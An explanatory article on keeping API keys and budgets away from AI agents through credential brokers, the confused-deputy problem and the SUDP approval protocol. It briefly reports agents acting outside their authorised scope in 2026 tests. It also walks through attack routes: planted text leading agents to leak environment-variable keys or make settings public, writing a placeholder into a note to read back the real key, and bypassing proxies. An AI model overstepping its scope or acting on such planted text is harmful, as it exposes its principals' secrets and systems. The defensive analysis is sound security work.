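# Shared budgets and credentials held for AI agents by a trusted intermediary

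## What it means to hold resources and credentials for AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and uses tools to take actions it chooses, such as searching a database, writing and running code, or placing an order. Most of these actions depend on another computer system, which requires payment or proof of authority before it acts. An agent therefore needs resources, such as a budget, and credentials, which are secrets (passwords, keys, tokens) that the other system accepts as proof of authority. When several agents need the same resource, the people who run them can give each agent its own copy, or they can leave the resource with a custodian, an intermediary that holds it and lets the agents use it under stated rules.

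Custody of this kind involves four parties. The principal is the person or organisation that authorises the agent to act and is responsible for what it does. The agent proposes and takes actions. The custodian holds the money or the credential. The service is the outside system that carries out the operation, such as a bank, data provider or cloud platform. The service usually checks only the credential, so anyone who presents a valid one can have the operation carried out.

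Papers use these terms differently. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent work, also counts agents and services as principals. The narrower usage, which excludes them, has an advantage when something goes wrong, because an agent cannot pay damages as a firm can.

### One firm and three shared assets

Suppose a firm runs three agents. A research agent gathers information, a coding agent writes software, and a review agent checks the code before it reaches customers. They share a $500 budget, one key to a paid API (an application programming interface, through which one program sends requests to another), and one key that allows changes to the firm's live system.

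Spending uses up a budget. If the research agent spends $300 of the shared $500, the other two have $200 left between them. If the firm just tells each agent that it may spend up to $500, the three can spend $1,500 in total, so somebody has to keep a single running count.

The API key is a string of characters, so it can be reused, and a copy works as well as the original. An agent that has read the key can use it repeatedly or pass it on, and the firm cannot count the copies. The firm can cancel the key at the service, but this also cuts off the two agents that did nothing wrong. Secrecy therefore matters for the key in a way that it does not for the budget, because knowing that $200 remains does not let anyone spend it.

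A single command run with the production key can delete a customer database. Cancelling the key afterwards does not restore the data, so any check has to come before the operation.

The intermediary can enforce a spending limit only if it also controls the keys that can incur charges. Each call with the paid API key costs money, so an agent with its own copy can call the provider directly and spend past the $500 without drawing on the budget. The bill for those calls arrives at the end of the month.

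### Possessing a credential and causing its use

An employee who may ask the accounts department to pay an invoice does not need the password to the firm's bank account. Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, build a protocol for AI agents on this separation between requesting an action and holding the credential for it. They define reusable authority as the ability to cause more than one operation at a service, using either the secret itself or anything derived from it that the service accepts. A temporary token that lasts an hour therefore gives its holder reusable authority for that hour, even though it is not the original key.

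Developers usually let an agent act by placing the secret where the agent runs, a practice that has been called "authorization by exposure". An attacker can then obtain the secret (extraction) or cause the service to carry out an operation that the user never authorised (misuse). Keeping the secret away from the agent deals with extraction fairly directly. It does much less to prevent misuse, because an agent that has never seen the production key can still take down the production system if the custodian approves every request.

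### The confused deputy

A program's permissions can be misused without being stolen. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a standard example in computer security, which happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on how people used the programming language, so the staff gave it permission to write to files in the system directory where those statistics were kept. The same directory held the billing records. A user who had learned the billing file's name entered it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, not the user's, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

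Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler running "with authority stemming from two sources", the user and itself, with no way to keep the two apart. He considers having the compiler refuse any output file in SYSX, but some users might have legitimate reasons to write there. Refusing BILL by name would not protect the other sensitive files in the directory or those added later. Tymshare added a system call that let a program declare which of its two authorities it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they took fourteen logical operators.

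*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term "ambient authority" for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. In the paper's analogy, doors have no keys and simply open for the right person, so visitors never have to consider which key belongs to which errand. Similarly, when a program opens a file on a Unix system, it supplies a name and the system looks up whether the program may proceed.

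The alternative is a capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a resource and carries permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT, and the user would give it another for the debugging file. A user without permission to write to BILL has no capability for it to give, and so can't trick the compiler into writing there. Miller and colleagues do not claim that capabilities prevent all confusion. A program that holds many capabilities and tries each until one works can still be confused, so someone still has to keep each capability tied to its purpose.

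An API key resembles a capability in that possession is enough to use it, but it lacks a restriction that Miller and colleagues consider essential. In the systems they favour, a program can pass a capability only to another program that it already has permission to reach, and the system distinguishes capabilities from ordinary data. An API key is ordinary data, so any agent that can send text can send the key. Their method for making access revocable does carry over to agents fairly well. The owner gives out a forwarder, which relays requests to the resource, and keeps the switch that turns the forwarder off. A custodian that relays requests to a paid API is in effect a forwarder that also applies rules.

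### How planted text misdirects an agent

Hardy's compiler took a file name from a stranger, whereas a language-model agent reads whole documents from strangers and may act on what they contain. Prompt injection means writing text that makes a model depart from its instructions. In the indirect form, the attacker leaves the text in a web page, an email or a file that the agent will later read. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the result as a confused deputy: the agent treats data as an instruction and uses the user's authority to carry out an action the attacker initiated.

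Two scenarios in @IT, a Japanese trade publication, show why possession and use of credentials need separate treatment. In one, an agent follows planted text and sends the credentials in its environment variables (settings that a program receives when it starts) to an outside address, leaking three API keys. In the other, an agent reads a sentence at the end of a document stating that the task requires sharing settings to be changed to fully public. The agent makes the change with its own legitimate permission, and nobody steals a key. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) likewise lists token theft and the confused deputy as separate threats. A custodian that never releases the keys prevents the theft in the first scenario but does not by itself prevent the change of settings in the second, because the agent would ask the custodian to make it.

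*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses "confused deputy" more strictly, for cases where an authenticated user lacks permission for a resource but the agent has it. For example, an employee asks for everyone's salary, and an agent with access to the personnel database complies. This definition excludes a stranger who plants text, because the stranger is not an authenticated user. It is still useful because it fits the custodian. If the research agent, which should not have access to the production system, asks for a production change, the custodian has the key and can comply. A custodian that checks only its own authority, and not the research agent's, repeats the compiler's error.

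Developers try to make models resist planted text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), lists detecting attacks, special training and marking text as data among the current attempts, but says that all of them impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not make one. It proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency as saying that such attacks "may never be totally mitigated". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the agency therefore advises reducing the risk and the impact, and considering whether a language model belongs in a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. This last consideration matters most for the production key.

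Capabilities also help less here than they did with the compiler. A coding agent can hold several clearly labelled capabilities and still pick the wrong one because of a sentence in a document. The firm can give the agent fewer capabilities and place the check outside the model. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that influences a decision from authority to make it. A retrieved document may supply facts for a report, but it has no role that entitles it to approve a disclosure, and something other than the model has to enforce that distinction.

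### Three ways to supply a key

A firm can give a copy of its API key to every agent, have a secrets manager give them the key on request, or have a custodian use the key on their behalf.

Copying credentials is the easiest approach, and some services support few alternatives. Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024 to connect models to tools. A small program called an MCP server turns the agent's requests into calls to the service. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) points out that MCP gained support in March 2025 for OAuth 2.1, a standard that lets programs obtain short-lived tokens of limited scope. But some services behind MCP servers do not support OAuth, so users give those servers long-lived API keys.

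A secrets manager stores keys centrally and controls who may fetch them. This is better than leaving keys in files, but the agent still ends up with the key. The coding agent identifies itself, and the manager checks its permission and sends the key. The manager isn't involved in the calls that follow, so it records only the retrieval, not how many calls the agent makes or whether it makes them for the firm or for an attacker who planted text for it to read. The key stays in the agent's memory and perhaps in its logs. Replacing the key regularly, known as rotation, limits how long a stolen copy works. Yu and colleagues credit secrets managers with mature storage and rotation, but find that the AI agent pattern from HashiCorp's Vault, one such manager, does not keep the key confidential once an attacker controls the agent. They drew up the criteria themselves to compare other systems with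 their own protocol, but this finding follows from the pattern's design.

A custodian keeps the key and never gives it to the agent. When the agent sends a request, the custodian checks it against its rules, attaches the key, calls the service and returns only the result. Software that does this for credentials is called a credential broker. A deceived agent can still ask for something harmful, but each request must go through the custodian, where the firm can refuse, count and record it. If the firm shuts the agent off, the agent has no copy of the key to use. The drawback is that Hardy's problem moves to the custodian, which now acts for three agents using keys that none of them has.

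In practice, whether an intermediary keeps a credential from an agent depends on what the agent can access. An MCP server that stores a key and offers the agent only a few tools is already a rough custodian, as long as the agent can't get into the server's files or memory another way. A coding agent that can run arbitrary commands on the same machine may well be able to.

### How common exposure is

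Skverer (2025), in *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, surveyed how MCP servers receive credentials. Skverer works at Astrix, a security company that sells credential management for agents. The Astrix team collected 5,205 repositories from GitHub and had a language model classify each project's README, the file that describes it. About 88 percent of the servers required credentials. About 53 percent relied on long-lived, static API keys or access tokens, and only 8.5 percent used OAuth. Of the servers that used API keys, 79 percent read them from environment variables.

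These figures are less reliable than they look. Roughly 30 percent of the repositories did not contain real MCP servers. The classifier read documentation but no code, and it labelled the credential type "unknown" for 26.4 percent of the servers. Skverer concedes that the model's answers to the yes-or-no question behind the 88 percent figure are probably inaccurate, and the sample leans towards popular projects. The gap between 53 and 8.5 percent is wide enough to remain even if many servers were misclassified, but the exact shares are unreliable. Reading a key from an environment variable also does not, by itself, leak it.

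*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined actual leakage through skills, which are packages of written instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. Many skills run directly on the user's machine and can read whatever the host program can read, which the paper identifies as ambient authority. The researchers drew a random sample of 17,022 skills from a snapshot of 170,226 on one marketplace, SkillsMP, taken on 12 February 2026. Keyword searches and code analysis reduced the sample to 3,156 candidates. The researchers ran each candidate in an isolated container with the agent Claude Code and fake, individually marked credentials, three times on ordinary tasks and three times with an instruction planted in the material that the skill processed. Three of the researchers reviewed the 1,427 skills that behaved suspiciously and judged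 907 harmless, 437 negligently vulnerable and 83 malicious.

That makes 520 leaking skills, or 3.1 percent of the sample. Of these, 466 were confirmed to leak at runtime and 54 only contained a key in their source code, though other work cites all 520 as exploitable. By Chen and colleagues' breakdown, 237 of the 520 leaked in at most one of the three ordinary runs and exposed a credential when the material contained planted text. So at most 283 skills, or 1.7 percent of the sample, leaked repeatedly without an attack, although Chen and colleagues describe all 466 as leaking in normal execution.

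Little of this exposure is malicious. Of the 1,371 problems in the negligently vulnerable skills, 1,007 came from debugging output. A developer prints a token to the screen during testing and forgets to remove the line. Agent frameworks capture this output and add it to the text that the model reads, where a later question or a planted instruction can retrieve it. Central storage would not help much, because a careless print statement can expose a key from a vault as easily as one from a file. The tool that Astrix released with its survey fetches a secret from a vault, then starts the MCP server with that secret in its environment variables. Chen and colleagues put some of their fake credentials in environment variables too. Skverer acknowledges that the tool does not change what a key can access or how long it lasts.

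The audit covered one marketplace and one agent, and limited each run to two minutes. Its code analysis handled only Python and JavaScript and did not follow a secret from one variable to another, so it probably missed some leaks. It also counted skills rather than installations, so it does not show how many people use each leaking skill.

After Chen and colleagues reported their findings, the marketplace removed the malicious skills, and most of the affected developers removed the hard-coded keys from their code. The same credentials remained in more than 50 independent forks, which are copies of the projects that other developers had made earlier. Deleting a key from the original project does not delete it from the forks, so an attacker can still use the key until its owner cancels it with the service.

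## How agents use a key they never hold

Several companies now offer credential brokers that give the coding agent a placeholder, a meaningless string where its programs expect a key. The broker swaps the placeholder for the real key after the request leaves the agent's machine.

### One request, from placeholder to reply

Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* follows a request through Agent Vault, an open-source broker that Infisical maintains. In the firm's case, the coding agent writes an ordinary web request to the paid API, with the placeholder in the header, where the key usually goes. A setting on the agent's machine sends outgoing traffic to the broker, which runs on a separate host. The broker identifies the agent, finds the rule for that destination and decrypts the real key into its memory. It then replaces the placeholder with the key and forwards the request.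 The service handles the request like any other authenticated one and replies to the broker, which passes the reply to the agent.

Web traffic is normally encrypted from sender to destination, so the broker cannot read or replace the text in it. In the usual solution, described in Anthropic's guide to secure deployment, the broker decrypts the request, changes it and encrypts it again. This requires the agent's machine to trust the broker's certificate. It also lets the broker read everything the agents exchange with the service, including any customer data.

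The rule about destinations stops the simplest attack, in which someone plants text instructing the agent to send its placeholder to an attacker's server, and the broker delivers the real key there. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, which documents a similar mechanism in the company's hosted agent service, strongly recommends listing the permitted hosts. Customers can also limit the swap to request headers, which is safer because programs often build the body of a request from whatever the agent is working on. If the swap also applied to bodies and the paid service stored notes, an agent could write its placeholder into a note, the broker would replace it with the real key, and the agent could then read the key back.

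The swap works only for programs that send the key unchanged. Some services, including Amazon's AWS, require the program to sign each request with its secret, and a signature computed from a placeholder is invalid. The protection also covers only outgoing traffic. If the paid service returns a new session token, the agent receives it unredacted and can reuse it. Anthropic tells customers to carry out such exchanges themselves and store the resulting token in the vault.

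The custodian can also perform the whole operation itself. For tasks such as signing, OpenAI advises customers to keep the credential in their own application and offer the operation to the agent as a tool. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) extends this approach with a prototype broker that limits each request to a set method, host, path and body structure. The broker rejects any authorization header the agent supplies, adds its own, and removes credentials from the reply. For SSH, a protocol for running commands on a remote machine, the broker runs the command itself. This gives the agent fewer ways to misuse the key, but someone has to describe every permitted request in advance.

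### Three models in one draft

*Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) sets out a more complete architecture. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft is dated 29 March 2026 and was due to expire on 30 September 2026. The IETF's Datatracker lists it as an individual submission with no stream, meaning that no IETF group had adopted it, so CB4A is one engineer's design and not a standard. Hartman supports the design with a threat analysis but gives no test results.

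Hartman describes three ways for a broker to give an agent access. In the proxy model, every request goes through the broker, which adds the real key. In the minting model, the broker uses the long-lived key to obtain a temporary token with fewer permissions, and the agent uses that token to call the service directly. In the wrapping model, the broker lends the agent the real key and schedules it to be revoked when the task ends or the time runs out.

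| | Proxy | Minted token | Lent key |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent holds | No credential for the service | A real credential, valid for seconds or minutes | The long-lived key |
| Delay | An extra network hop on every call | One request to the broker per token | None on the calls |
| Compatibility | Any service whose requests the broker can handle | Services that issue short-lived tokens | Any service, though revocation depends on how it manages keys |
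| Damage if the agent is compromised | An attacker can send whatever the broker allows | An attacker can use the token until it expires | An attacker can use the key until revocation succeeds |

Hartman recommends minting tokens wherever the service supports it, as AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and GitHub do. The agent then calls the service directly, so the broker does not become a bottleneck or a single point of failure for every call. The service's token system determines how narrow a token can be. If the cloud platform cannot issue a token for just one database, the coding agent gets more access than it needs, however carefully the firm writes its policy.

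If the provider accepts only long-lived keys, the proxy suits the firm's paid API key better than minting or lending. Minting is impossible in that case, and lending is risky because all three agents depend on the same key. When the broker revokes it after the coding agent's task, the research and review agents lose access too, unless the provider lets the firm create a separate key for each loan. If revocation fails, the coding agent keeps a working key indefinitely. Hartman advises against lending for new integrations and reserves it for old services with no alternative. The production key suits minting if the live system runs on one of the large cloud platforms.

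Under the proxy model, the damage a compromised agent can do by misusing a key depends on what the broker's rules permit. Hartman rates the damage from a compromised agent as "minimal", which is right about theft of the key but not about misuse.

### What the extra step costs in time

The few available measurements come from quite different systems. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a broker that makes several checks, obtains a narrow credential and records the operation for each change to a live system. Direct changes on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, took 12.5 milliseconds, and the broker added 28.2. Direct changes to AWS security settings took 85 milliseconds, and the broker added 136.9. The estimated totals, about 41 and 222 milliseconds, are roughly three times as long as the direct calls. A broker that only swaps a placeholder does much less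 work per request, so it probably adds less delay.

In *VET Your Agent* (2025), calls to language models took about 1 to 20 percent longer when they went through proxies running in protected hardware. Those proxies were meant to prove what an agent had sent, not to hide a key, but the traffic takes a similar route in both cases.

The delay is small compared with a language model's typical response time, which *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) puts at between 500 milliseconds and 30 seconds. But it adds up when an agent makes many calls in a row. A delay of 136.9 milliseconds on each of 200 AWS changes, for example, adds about 27 seconds. Infisical therefore recommends placing the broker close to the agent, though it gives no measurements of its own.

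### Nine steps to a temporary token

Suppose the firm's live system runs on a cloud platform that issues short-lived tokens, and the coding agent needs to read the system's error logs. Reading them doesn't require the production key's power to change anything, so a narrower token suits this task.

The agent needs an identity before it can ask for a credential. Hartman uses SPIFFE, an existing framework for giving running software an identity that other software can verify. A program called SPIRE checks the machine and the process that the agent runs in, then issues a certificate or signed token that lasts one hour by default. The identity names the user and the session. When it expires, the agent cannot renew it and has to go through the check again. The certificate identifies the process making a request, but it does not guarantee how the model will behave. If the coding agent reads planted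 text and starts following it, the certificate remains valid because the process is the same.

In the first of the nine steps, the agent fills in a request envelope, a signed record of the agent's identity, the service, the action, the resource, the permissions requested and how long they should last. In Hartman's example, the agent requests permission to post a message in a Slack channel for 60 seconds. In the second step, the agent sends the envelope to the policy component over a connection on which both sides present certificates. In the third, the policy component compares the request with the firm's written rules and the agent's usual behaviour. It can approve the request in full or in part, deny it or pass it to a person.

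After an approval, the policy component sends a signed decision to the delivery component. The delivery component fetches the long-lived credential from the vault, uses it to obtain a temporary token from the cloud platform, and erases its copy of the credential. It then returns the token to the agent, which uses it to read the logs directly. When the token expires, the agent must prove its identity again to get another. A final log entry records the whole sequence.

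The policy component decides whether a request is acceptable, and a separate delivery component handles the credentials. Separating them makes sense because they are open to different attacks. Crafted input is most likely to reach the policy component, which has to read material that agents write, but that component has no key to reveal. The delivery component can get the keys, but it acts only on signed decisions. Hartman also requires a typed policy language, which treats each field of the envelope as data of a fixed type and never inserts it into the text of a rule.

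Hartman concludes that "compromise of one does not yield the other". This is true of the keys, but only partly true of the access they provide. An attacker who controls the policy component can sign approvals, and the delivery component will issue tokens for those approvals. If the attacker can also use an agent's identity, they can obtain tokens to change the production system without learning the production key.

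### Why the agent's reasons do not count

The envelope also has a field for the agent's justification, such as "reading logs to find the cause of a crash". Hartman forbids the policy component from evaluating this text when it makes a decision. Investigators can use the text as evidence after an incident.

The broker does not consider an agent's reason when deciding whether to approve a request, although a manager would usually want to know an employee's. The broker exists partly to limit the damage from an agent that someone has deceived or taken over, and such an agent writes its own justification. If a good reason made approval more likely, an attacker would only need to plant text that includes one. A deceived agent may sincerely believe its reason, for example if it has read a false bug report and wants access to fix the bug. If the broker used a language model to judge the reason, the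 agent's explanation could also contain a prompt injection.

The agent also writes the other fields, including the action and the resource. The policy component does use those, and they limit what the agent gets. If the coding agent asks to read the error logs when it wants to delete the customer database, it receives a token for reading error logs. A false justification, by contrast, doesn't change the token's permissions, so the agent loses nothing by giving one.

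A manipulated justification can still influence a human approver, even though it can't influence the software. When the policy component passes a request to a person, the approver's screen shows the justification next to the requested action. Hartman is therefore too optimistic in saying that no risk remains if developers follow the specification. Hiding the justification would remove its influence, but would also give the approver less information when a request is unusual but legitimate.

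### Binding the token to one agent

Like a key, a minted token can leak from the agent's memory, and anyone who copies an ordinary token can use it until it expires. To prevent such use, Hartman uses DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), a 2023 internet specification.

The agent creates a pair of mathematically linked keys, one private and one public. It keeps the private key and gives the public key to the delivery component, which ties the new token to that public key. With every call, the agent sends the token and a signature made with the private key, and the service uses the public key to check that the signature matches the token. A thief who finds the token in a log cannot use it without the private key, which is needed to produce the signature.

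*Delegation Without Trust* reports a small test of this kind of binding. The test broker, about 160 lines of Python, issued short-lived tokens bound to an agent's SPIFFE identity. Stealing and replaying a token worked in the default setup but failed with the broker. This shows that the check works in the case it was written for, but it is weaker evidence about an attacker who can adapt. Hartman acknowledges, for instance, that stealing the private key along with the token would defeat DPoP. An attacker who controls the agent can have it sign requests without stealing either one, so DPoP is useful mainly against leaks.

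DPoP also limits where the minting model works as intended, because the service has to check the signature. If it can't, Hartman has the agent send its calls to a proxy at the broker, which checks the signature and then adds the real credential. The full version of the recommended model therefore works only with services that issue short-lived tokens and support DPoP. For any other service, the firm still needs a proxy. The draft isn't entirely consistent about whether DPoP is required. Its security section requires it, but its minimum version includes minted tokens and leaves DPoP for the next level up.

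### Closing the other routes

Everything so far assumes that the agent goes through the broker. If the coding agent can open the vault, it can take the keys and ignore the rules. It may also find another working credential, such as an old key a developer left in a configuration file, and call the service without the broker.

Hartman's first requirement is that the agent has no network connection to the vault, no permission to read secrets and no access to the files that store them. His second is that the network blocks routes that bypass the intermediary. This comes from experience with cloud access security brokers, products that companies use to control how employees use online services. Relying on the user's software to send its traffic through the broker proved weaker than having the network block the other routes. The same applies to AI agents. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported tests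 in 2026 in which agents acted outside their authorised scope.

A proxy setting on the agent's machine doesn't force traffic through the proxy, so some traffic may bypass it even when the agent isn't trying to evade it. Anthropic points out that some programs ignore the standard settings and connect directly. The built-in function for web requests in Node.js, a system for running JavaScript, does this unless the developer turns on an option available in recent versions. A firm can prevent these direct connections with a firewall that blocks all outgoing traffic except traffic to the broker. It can also run the agent in a container (an isolated environment for software) with no network connection and give it a single channel to a proxy outside. With either measure, a program that ignores the proxy settings can't connect at all.

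A proxy that enforces the list of permitted hosts without decrypting traffic can check only the host name that the agent's program supplies, and Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to disguise its real destination. The agent can also leak data by sending it to a permitted host. The broker should be reachable only from the private network where the agents run, because, as Infisical notes, strangers could make authenticated calls through a public broker. Infisical also advises against running the agent and the broker as containers on the same machine, because they would share the core of the operating system and a single flaw there could expose the keys.

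Hartman recommends blocking direct network traffic between agents and brokered services, but minted tokens are meant to let agents call those services directly. He suggests placing a small program beside the agent that lets an outgoing call through only if it carries a token from the broker. This would resolve the conflict, but it brings back an intermediary on every call, which minting was supposed to avoid, though the extra hop is short if the program runs on the same machine as the agent.

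Hartman recommends comparing the service's logs with the broker's to find calls that get past these controls. If the paid API lists 1,000 calls and the broker recorded 940, something made 60 calls by another route. The comparison finds a bypass only after it has happened, so it is more useful for the paid API key than for the production key. It also requires the service to give its customers detailed logs.

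### Brokers in use

Anthropic adopted this separation in Managed Agents, a service that runs Claude agents for customers. It had first run the model's control program and the code that Claude writes in the same container as the credentials. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, a prompt injection could then expose the credentials just by getting Claude to read its own environment. The engineers considered giving the agent narrower tokens, but they moved the credentials out of its reach instead because they felt that narrower tokens relied on an assumption about what Claude could not do with them, and that this assumption would weaken as the models improved.

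Managed Agents has two ways to let Claude use a credential without holding it. For tools that use the Model Context Protocol, Claude calls a proxy with a token for the current session, and the proxy fetches the real credential from a vault and contacts the service. For Git, which programmers use to track changes to code, Anthropic uses the access token to copy the repository when it sets up the sandbox, and adds the token to the repository's connection settings. Claude can then send and receive changes without handling the token. Claude can also run commands in the sandbox, and the engineers don't explain how they prevent code there from reading those settings.

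The company added placeholder keys in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, they work with most command-line programs that send their key in a web request, and running sessions pick up the new key when a customer replaces one in the vault. The vault's credentials apply to every agent in a session. If the firm wants to keep the production key from the research agent, it would do better to run that agent in a separate session with its own vault.

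OpenAI offers a very similar arrangement for sandboxes that it hosts. It keeps one list of hosts that the sandbox may contact and another of hosts that may receive the real key. The research agent could then read a public website without any chance of the broker sending the paid API key there. When a customer replaces a key, an existing sandbox keeps the old one until the customer starts a new session, unlike in Anthropic's service. Deleting a key from OpenAI's vault doesn't cancel it with the provider or stop a running session. A firm that suspects a leak therefore has to cancel the key with the provider, stop the session and put a new key in the vault.

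Docker, whose software runs programs in containers, likewise has a sandbox proxy that inserts real credentials only into requests to configured hosts. Organisations can also run a broker themselves. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare system in which each agent has a companion container that holds its credentials and adds them to outgoing requests. An audit of the agents had found credentials in start-up scripts, workspace files and configuration files that any user of the machine could read.

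*Never Give an AI Agent a Credential* (Bhinder, 2026) describes how the company TRM Labs adapted Agent Vault to read secrets from HashiCorp Vault, where the company already stored them. An AI agent wrote the code, and Bhinder tested it with a real vault, checking that a replaced secret reached the outgoing request. Reviewing agents then found several mistakes. For example, the broker loaded a token at start-up but never validated it, so a bad token would have caused a silent failure later. The account is open about such errors, but Bhinder built the feature and reports no attack on the finished broker.

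The most detailed test also comes from a product's maker. On 27 September 2026, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues tested Corvic Security Vault, a product of the company they work for (*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, 2026). They ran code inside the product's sandbox and looked for credentials in the environment variables, 12 common file locations and the headers of a request before it left, but found none. An authenticated call to GitHub succeeded, which showed that the broker was adding the key out of the code's reach. The key did not appear in the responses from three websites that send back whatever they receive, and a service unconnected to GitHub refused the code's request because it arrived without a credential.

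All 16 checks had the expected security result. The researchers describe this as a small functional test. They did not try redirected requests or a permitted destination that an attacker had taken over. Their search for credentials relied on known patterns, so it could have missed a key in an unfamiliar format.

An ordinary call to an economic data service run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, which the researchers had connected to the sandbox, failed. The service requires the key in the web address, but the broker's settings put it in a header, so the service rejected the request. No key leaked, but the agent could not do its work. Agent Vault's placeholders are meant to avoid this problem, because the broker replaces them wherever they appear in the request, whatever format the service requires. However, the broker will also replace them in places where a key should never go.

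Kenney and colleagues also rated eight risks before and after adding the broker. By their own estimate, the risk from a key with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15 on a scale that goes up to 25, because the broker does not change which actions the service allows with that key.

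## How permission is tied to one operation and passed between agents

Even if the coding agent never sees the production key, planted text can lead it to request a harmful change that the broker's rules allow. The rules cover kinds of requests, so nobody has reviewed this specific one. A stricter design requires someone to approve each exact operation before the broker uses a key for it.

### The Agent Secret Use problem

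Yu and colleagues describe what they call the Agent Secret Use problem, in which an agent has to get a service to perform operations on a user's behalf without ever gaining reusable authority there. They list seven properties that a solution might have.

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Authorization verifiability | Every operation has an approval that investigators can trace to the user |
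| Operation binding | Nobody can use an approval for a different operation |
| Use boundedness | Operations stay within the number and period the user approved |
| Confidentiality under requester compromise | An attacker who controls the agent does not get the secret |
| Confidentiality under storage breach | An attacker who copies the custodian's stored data does not get the secret |
| Confidentiality under runtime-memory compromise | An attacker who reads the custodian's memory while it works does not get the secret |
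| Rotation forward secrecy | A secret stolen in one period does not expose the secrets of other periods |

A system solves the problem if the first four properties hold against an attacker who controls both the agent and the network. The other three concern attackers who have also compromised the custodian. The brokers in the previous section mainly provide the fourth property.

### One grant for one operation

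Yu and colleagues' solution, the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol (SUDP), involves the agent, a custodian and an authoriser, who is usually a person with a phone or laptop. Suppose the coding agent wants to add a column to the customer table in the live database.

The agent makes its usual call, with a reference in place of the key. Software outside the agent turns the call into a fixed description of the operation. The description lists the action, the credential, the details of the change, who may redeem the approval, when it expires and how many times it may be used. The custodian adds a random value that works only once and expires within minutes.

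The authoriser's device then displays the operation. If the authoriser approves, the device signs the value

β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o)),

where o is the description, r is the random value, the label marks the purpose of the signature, and ‖ means joining pieces of data together. H is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. Any change to the operation changes β. The device signs with a passkey, a credential that stays on the device and that its owner unlocks with a fingerprint or a PIN. The signed approval is the grant.

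When the grant arrives, the custodian first crosses r off its list. r stays crossed off even if a later check fails, so nobody can submit the same grant twice. The custodian then checks the expiry time, recomputes β from the description it received, and verifies the signature. If an attacker has replaced "add a column" with "delete the table", the two values of β differ and the custodian refuses. If every check passes, it decrypts the production key, makes the call itself and returns only the result to the agent.

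The authoriser can also sign a standing grant, which allows repeated use until it expires. Yu and colleagues suggest standing grants for low-risk, repetitive work such as reading an inbox. The firm might use one for the paid API key and require a fresh grant for every use of the production key. Both formally satisfy operation binding, but in practice a standing grant for "any request to the paid API" restricts the agent very little, because planted text can cause any request of that kind without anyone seeing it first.

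### How an approval unlocks the key

In SUDP, the approval also supplies part of what is needed to decrypt the secret. The custodian encrypts all the service secrets with one key, K. It then encrypts K separately for each enrolled passkey, using a wrapping key that only that passkey can reproduce. The custodian erases the wrapping keys after setup and keeps only the encrypted data.

When the authoriser approves an operation, a single touch signs the grant and recreates the wrapping key. The authoriser's device sends this key to the custodian inside the grant. The custodian uses it to decrypt the key K, then uses K to decrypt the secrets. A thief who copies the custodian's disk therefore can't decrypt the secrets without an authoriser's passkey. The grant must stay secret because anyone who reads it obtains the wrapping key. If the grant travels through the agent, the authoriser's device must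 first encrypt it for the custodian.

Two layers make it easier to change who can approve. To add an approver, the firm makes one more encrypted copy of K and leaves the existing approvers' passkeys alone. But the default design also stores a copy of every approver's wrapping key among the encrypted secrets, so the custodian can replace K without every approver present. Each approval briefly exposes all these wrapping keys in the custodian's memory. An attacker who captures one can use it until that approver's passkey is used in a key change. Yu and colleagues offer an alternative that avoids this weakness but requires every approver to take part in each key change.

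Standing grants, which let the custodian act repeatedly on one approval, also weaken the arrangement because the custodian has to keep the wrapping key for as long as the grant lasts. During that time, it can unlock the secrets without the authoriser present.

### The proofs, the delay and the comparison

Yu and colleagues prove six of the seven properties under standard cryptographic assumptions. The proofs also require three conditions that cryptography cannot guarantee. The description must include every detail that affects what the service will do, the authoriser's screen must show it accurately, and the operation must not depend on anything the agent can change after approval. If the authoriser approves running a deployment script and the coding agent edits the script before the custodian runs it, the signature is still valid even though the operation has changed. To prevent this, the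 description would have to include a hash of the script. The researchers wrote the proofs by hand and leave checking them with automated tools to future work.

Rotation forward secrecy, one of the six, depends partly on the service. The custodian can renew its own encryption at any time, but a stolen API key keeps working until the service cancels it. Secrecy of the custodian's memory is the property that SUDP cannot provide alone, because the custodian has to decrypt the key to use it, and an attacker inside the custodian at that moment can read it. Preventing this takes protected hardware, which isolates a program's memory from the rest of the machine.

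SUDP added 0.76 milliseconds to a call, raising the average from 0.45 to 1.21 milliseconds over 100 runs on one machine. Under a standing grant, the recurring steps took 0.52 milliseconds. These tests used software in place of a real passkey and did not involve a person. An authoriser who spends ten seconds reading a request would add more than ten thousand times as much delay as the protocol.

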